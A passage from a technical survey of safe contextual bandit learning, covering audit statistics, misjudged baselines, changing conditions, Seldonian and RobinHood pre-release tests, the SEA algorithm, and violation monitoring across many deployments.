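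Even a system that complies will often fail such a test. If its true violation rate is 0.05%, half the limit, 3,000 audits will find at least one violation 78% of the time. The bound also applies only to the sampled population as a whole. If a fifth of the viewers are children, about 600 of the 3,000 audits concern them, so a clean result shows only that the rate for children is below 0.5%.

### A baseline or safe action that the operator misjudges

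Conservative algorithms that take the baseline's reward as known can violate the intended constraint if the figure they are given is too low. Suppose the operator enters 0.50 for A, but A now earns 0.60. With α = 0.1, the learner should earn at least 0.54 per round, but its check requires only 0.45. An action that earns 0.46 can then pass the check indefinitely. A figure that is too high only makes the learner more cautious. The variant by Kazerouni and colleagues for an unknown baseline avoids this error by estimating the baseline's reward during use.

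A per-round method assumes that its safe action, A, stays within the violation budget, and never tests that assumption. If A breaks the constraint in 6% of rounds, the learner exceeds the budget of 0.05 every time it plays A alone, which happens more often when its estimates for the other actions are more uncertain.

Auditing A beforehand would reveal this, but certifying a margin close to the true one takes many audits. If 200 audits find two violations, the average number for a 1% rate, the 95% upper bound on A's rate is about 3.1%. This is within the budget but leaves a certified margin of 0.019 instead of 0.04. The methods of Pacchiano and colleagues and of Pandit and colleagues both lose more reward as this margin shrinks. If the operator claims a larger margin than exists, the cap on the penalty weight in Pandit and colleagues' method may be too low to enforce the budget.

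Das and colleagues don't need a separately certified safe action, because at least one action always meets a floor set relative to the baseline's average reward, however poor the baseline is. Dragazis and Pacchiano don't need one either, because they use a zero dose as the fallback. Meeting the constraint doesn't make either fallback harmless, since a patient can also suffer from receiving no treatment.

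### Conditions that change

Most of the proofs assume that an action's expected cost in a given context stays the same. Suppose action B's violation rate rises from 0.04 to 0.10 after 50,000 plays. If the learner averages over all plays, its estimate takes another 10,000 plays to reach the budgeted rate of 0.05. B causes 1,000 violations in those 10,000 plays, where the budget allows 500. An average over only the latest 2,000 plays reaches 0.05 about 333 plays after the change.

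However, discarding old data conflicts with the pessimistic test. A learner that keeps only 2,000 plays could never accumulate the roughly 34,500 observations it needed in the previous section before playing B alone. In a changing environment, an operator must either rely on data that may be out of date or have too little data to show that a profitable action is safe.

The Lagrangian update again responds to the actual costs. Suppose its prediction for B is still 0.04. With a step of 0.5, the weight takes about 100 rounds to rise enough for the algorithm to start choosing A. With a step of 0.003, the theoretical recommendation for a run of 100,000 rounds, it takes about 16,000 rounds.

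With a fixed penalty weight, a rise in one action's violation rate can make the system switch to an action that violates the constraint more often still, even when the new rate is known. At μ = 0.9, B originally scores 0.564 and C scores 0.53, so the system plays B. When B's violation rate rises to 0.10, its score falls to 0.51 and the system switches to C, which violates the constraint three times as often as B now does.

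Recent work covers some forms of change but not this one. Das and colleagues allow the distribution of contexts to drift between periods, but assume that each action's average effect does not depend on the context, so only the noise changes. They argue this is realistic when each site also tests a control action and the learner uses the difference in reward between the two actions, because influences such as the weather affect both. Their bound on breaches of the reward floor applies only to this setting. They test the method under abrupt, gradual and periodic drift. They also cite earlier methods for rewards that change over time, which give old data less weight and assume a limit on the total change.

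The system's own actions can change the environment too. Bastani and colleagues used data from five earlier airline email campaigns to estimate how relevant each email was to each customer. Customers were less likely to click in the seventh campaign if the sixth had been irrelevant to them, even after allowing for the relevance of the seventh. The researchers caution that the data are observational and the result is only suggestive.

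They model customers who may leave after poor recommendations, and prove that no algorithm can keep them all. In this model, classical bandit algorithms eventually drive every customer away because they never stop exploring. Their own algorithm first selects products that suit a large share of customers, then explores only among those. It keeps many mainstream customers but gives up those with unusual tastes.

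Departures also distort the count of violations, because the people the system served worst no longer appear in it. If all the children stopped using the film recommender, B's observed violation rate would fall from 0.04 to 0.01 even though the system had not improved.

### Tests before release

Some systems get no feedback on violations once they are in use, as in the setting of Balakrishnan and colleagues. An operator can then test a policy on labelled data beforehand. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose a framework for this and call the algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user writes a function g that is positive when a policy's behaviour is unacceptable, and sets δ. The algorithm then does the following:

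1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. On one part it looks for a candidate policy that performs well and that it expects to pass the later test.
3. On the other part it computes an upper bound on the candidate's g that is valid with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is at most 0, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy is then at most δ. Returning no policy counts as acceptable, so the guarantee holds for any amount of data, but with little data the operator may not get a new policy. The split is necessary because a search through many policies tends to find one whose violations happen to be rare in the data it searched, so the policy has to be tested on data the search didn't use.

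For the running example, g is the violation rate minus 0.05. If B's observed rate is 0.04 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 labelled outcomes before B passes. Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, requires about 1,040. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but strictly false assumption like this one. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) defends the compromise because strict versions tend to need too much data to be practical.

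The approximation is least reliable for rare violations. An action with a violation rate of 6% exceeds the budget, but 20 labelled trials of it contain no violations 29% of the time. The sample then has no variation, so the t-test's upper bound is 0 and the action passes.

If the labels come from a log of the old system, the test also has to correct for how often that system chose each action. It divides each outcome by the probability with which the old policy took the logged action, so rarely chosen actions count for more. This makes the estimate noisier, and *Improving Offline Contextual Bandits with Distributional Robustness* (2020) warns that the variance can be high when the new policy differs much from the old one. If the old system played A 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random among all three actions, it played B with probability 1/30, so each logged play of B counts 30 times.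 With a standard bound that adjusts to the observed variance, B then needs about 135,000 logged rounds to pass at δ = 0.05. If the old system never played B, no amount of logged data is enough.

In one test of their framework, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's, whereas the quasi-Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error within 0.05 with about 95% probability. In another test, they predicted whether students' average grades would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Two existing fairness methods each violated at least one definition, and only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five.

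Their third test compared the Seldonian algorithm with a standard learner whose objective penalised low blood sugar. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, both adjusted the rule for insulin doses before meals. The Seldonian algorithm was also constrained not to make low blood sugar more common than under the initial rule. This is the earlier baseline test on compliance, applied once before release. Despite the penalty, the standard learner often proposed rules that made low blood sugar more common, because it chose the rule that looked best in limited data. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The researchers stress that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

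In a separate simulation on job applicants, the penalty weight needed to keep a measure of discrimination below 0.1 was about 4.9. That figure came from averaging over 1,000 artificial datasets, which a real user doesn't have.

RobinHood, published by Metevier and colleagues in 2019, applies the same approach to contextual bandits that learn from logs. The user writes the constraint as a formula, such as the difference in false approval rates between men and women who apply for a loan. The algorithm uses 40% of the training data to search for a candidate policy. It scores each policy by its estimated reward if it expects the policy to pass the safety test, and otherwise by a penalty that increases with the expected violation. The safety test puts a confidence interval around each quantity in the formula and finds the worst combination of values within those intervals. If the false approval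 rate is between 8% and 12% for women and between 5% and 9% for men, the difference could be as large as 7 percentage points. If the limit is 5 points, the algorithm returns no solution.

Metevier and colleagues prove that their algorithm, RobinHood, returns an unfair policy with probability at most δ. They also prove that if some policy satisfies the constraint by a margin, the probability that RobinHood returns a fair policy approaches 1 as the log grows. They applied it to loan approval, criminal recidivism and a tutoring system. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) objects that RobinHood's search treats the problem as a black box, which makes it hard to use with large, high-dimensional datasets.

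### Improving a policy from its own logs

A single test before release yields a fixed policy. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) repeats the comparison during use so that the system can keep learning. Its Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) starts by choosing actions with the baseline policy and logs each context, action and reward, along with the action's probability. SEA trains a new policy on this log, but the new policy doesn't choose actions until the lower confidence bound on its reward is at least the upper bound on the current policy's. The new policy then replaces the current one and produces data on actions that the baseline rarely chose.

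According to the theorem, at any one time the algorithm avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is 90% at the SEA paper's setting of δ = 0.05. This bound doesn't cover a whole run with a comparison in every round. The proof also has a gap, because it uses a confidence bound for a policy chosen independently of the data, whereas SEA trains and evaluates the new policy on the same log. Thomas and colleagues split their data to avoid this problem. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022) offers an alternative, since its bounds for improving on an existing system don't require held-out data.

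Jagerman and colleagues tested SEA on text classification and on ranking search results with simulated clicks. It never fell below the baseline, and they observed no harmful deployments. But when clicks were almost random, SEA never deployed a new ranker on two of the three ranking datasets, while an online method without a safety check improved. On the third dataset, that online method fell below the baseline early on.

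A version of SEA that compares plain averages, without confidence bounds, was just as safe in these tests and often learned faster. After 10,000 rounds on a newsgroup dataset, its total reward was 1,936 higher than the baseline's, compared with 1,083 higher for SEA. The bounds require extra data but didn't make SEA visibly safer in these experiments, which had too few bad outcomes to show how the two versions compare in rare cases.

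SEA compares policies on reward, so the new policy can still break a behavioural constraint more often than the old one. An operator could run the same comparison on compliance, but the log would have to include violation labels. If those labels exist only before release, the compliance guarantee can't cover updates the system makes from its logs after release.

### Many deployments, monitoring and a way back

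A small δ becomes less reassuring when an operator runs many copies of a system. Suppose there are 1,000 independent deployments with δ = 0.001, and each guarantee fails with exactly that probability. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To reduce this to 5%, the operator needs a δ of about 0.00005. With Hoeffding's inequality, the smaller δ requires about 43% more data for the same precision.

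A smaller δ doesn't protect against a mistake that all the systems share. If all 1,000 systems use the model without an age feature, the guarantee for children fails in all of them. To notice such failures, operators need a monitor that doesn't rely on the learner's model.

A simple monitor counts violations in blocks of 1,000 rounds and returns control to the baseline once a block reaches 65. If the system plays B, a block contains 40 violations on average, and the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 8,000 per block, or a little over 1% in 100,000 rounds. If the system switches to C at the start of a block, the count reaches 65 after about 217 rounds. At a violation rate of 6%, just over the budget, each block has roughly a 27% chance of triggering the alarm, so detection takes close to four blocks on average. A lower threshold would shorten this delay but interrupt a compliant system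 more often.

The monitor's test also has to account for repeated checks. An ordinary 95% test produces a false alarm in about one in twenty checks, so an operator who ran it daily would soon abandon a system that works. If violations take 1,000 rounds to be reported, C causes about 300 more before anyone can react. Where violations leave no trace in the log, the monitor depends on random audits, and the speed of those audits limits how quickly it can detect a problem.

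Returning to the baseline helps only if the baseline is still acceptable. The operator can check this by keeping a small random share of traffic, say 5%, on the baseline throughout. If violations rise only under the learner, the learner is causing the increase, and returning to the baseline will work. If they rise in both groups, the environment has probably changed, and the baseline may also be over budget. The operator then needs a different fallback. Keeping the comparison group reduces reward somewhat, but it supplies current figures for the baseline, which conservative methods need anyway.

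### Use in live systems

Jagerman and colleagues reported in 2020 that companies had made only limited use of online bandit learning because early exploration can harm users. They wrote that companies usually deploy a new policy from time to time, after it has done well on held-out data. In their experiments, the version of SEA without confidence bounds represents this practice, and it has no proved guarantee.

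None of the live uses of bandits mentioned in the works discussed here has a proved limit on behavioural violations. Uber and others use Foster and Rakhlin's exploration rule, but the theory behind it bounds only regret. The method of Daulton and colleagues for video uploads at Facebook has no proof about violations. The airline studied by Bastani and colleagues used a version of their relevance score in a live pilot. That score predicts what a customer will like, and their performance proof covers a different algorithm.

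All the tests described here of methods with a proved limit on lost reward or violations used simulations or recorded data. None ran in a live recommender, a mobile health service or a router that assigns queries to language models. Companies may use such methods without publishing the results, but the published tests don't show how often the assumptions behind the guarantees hold in a working product.
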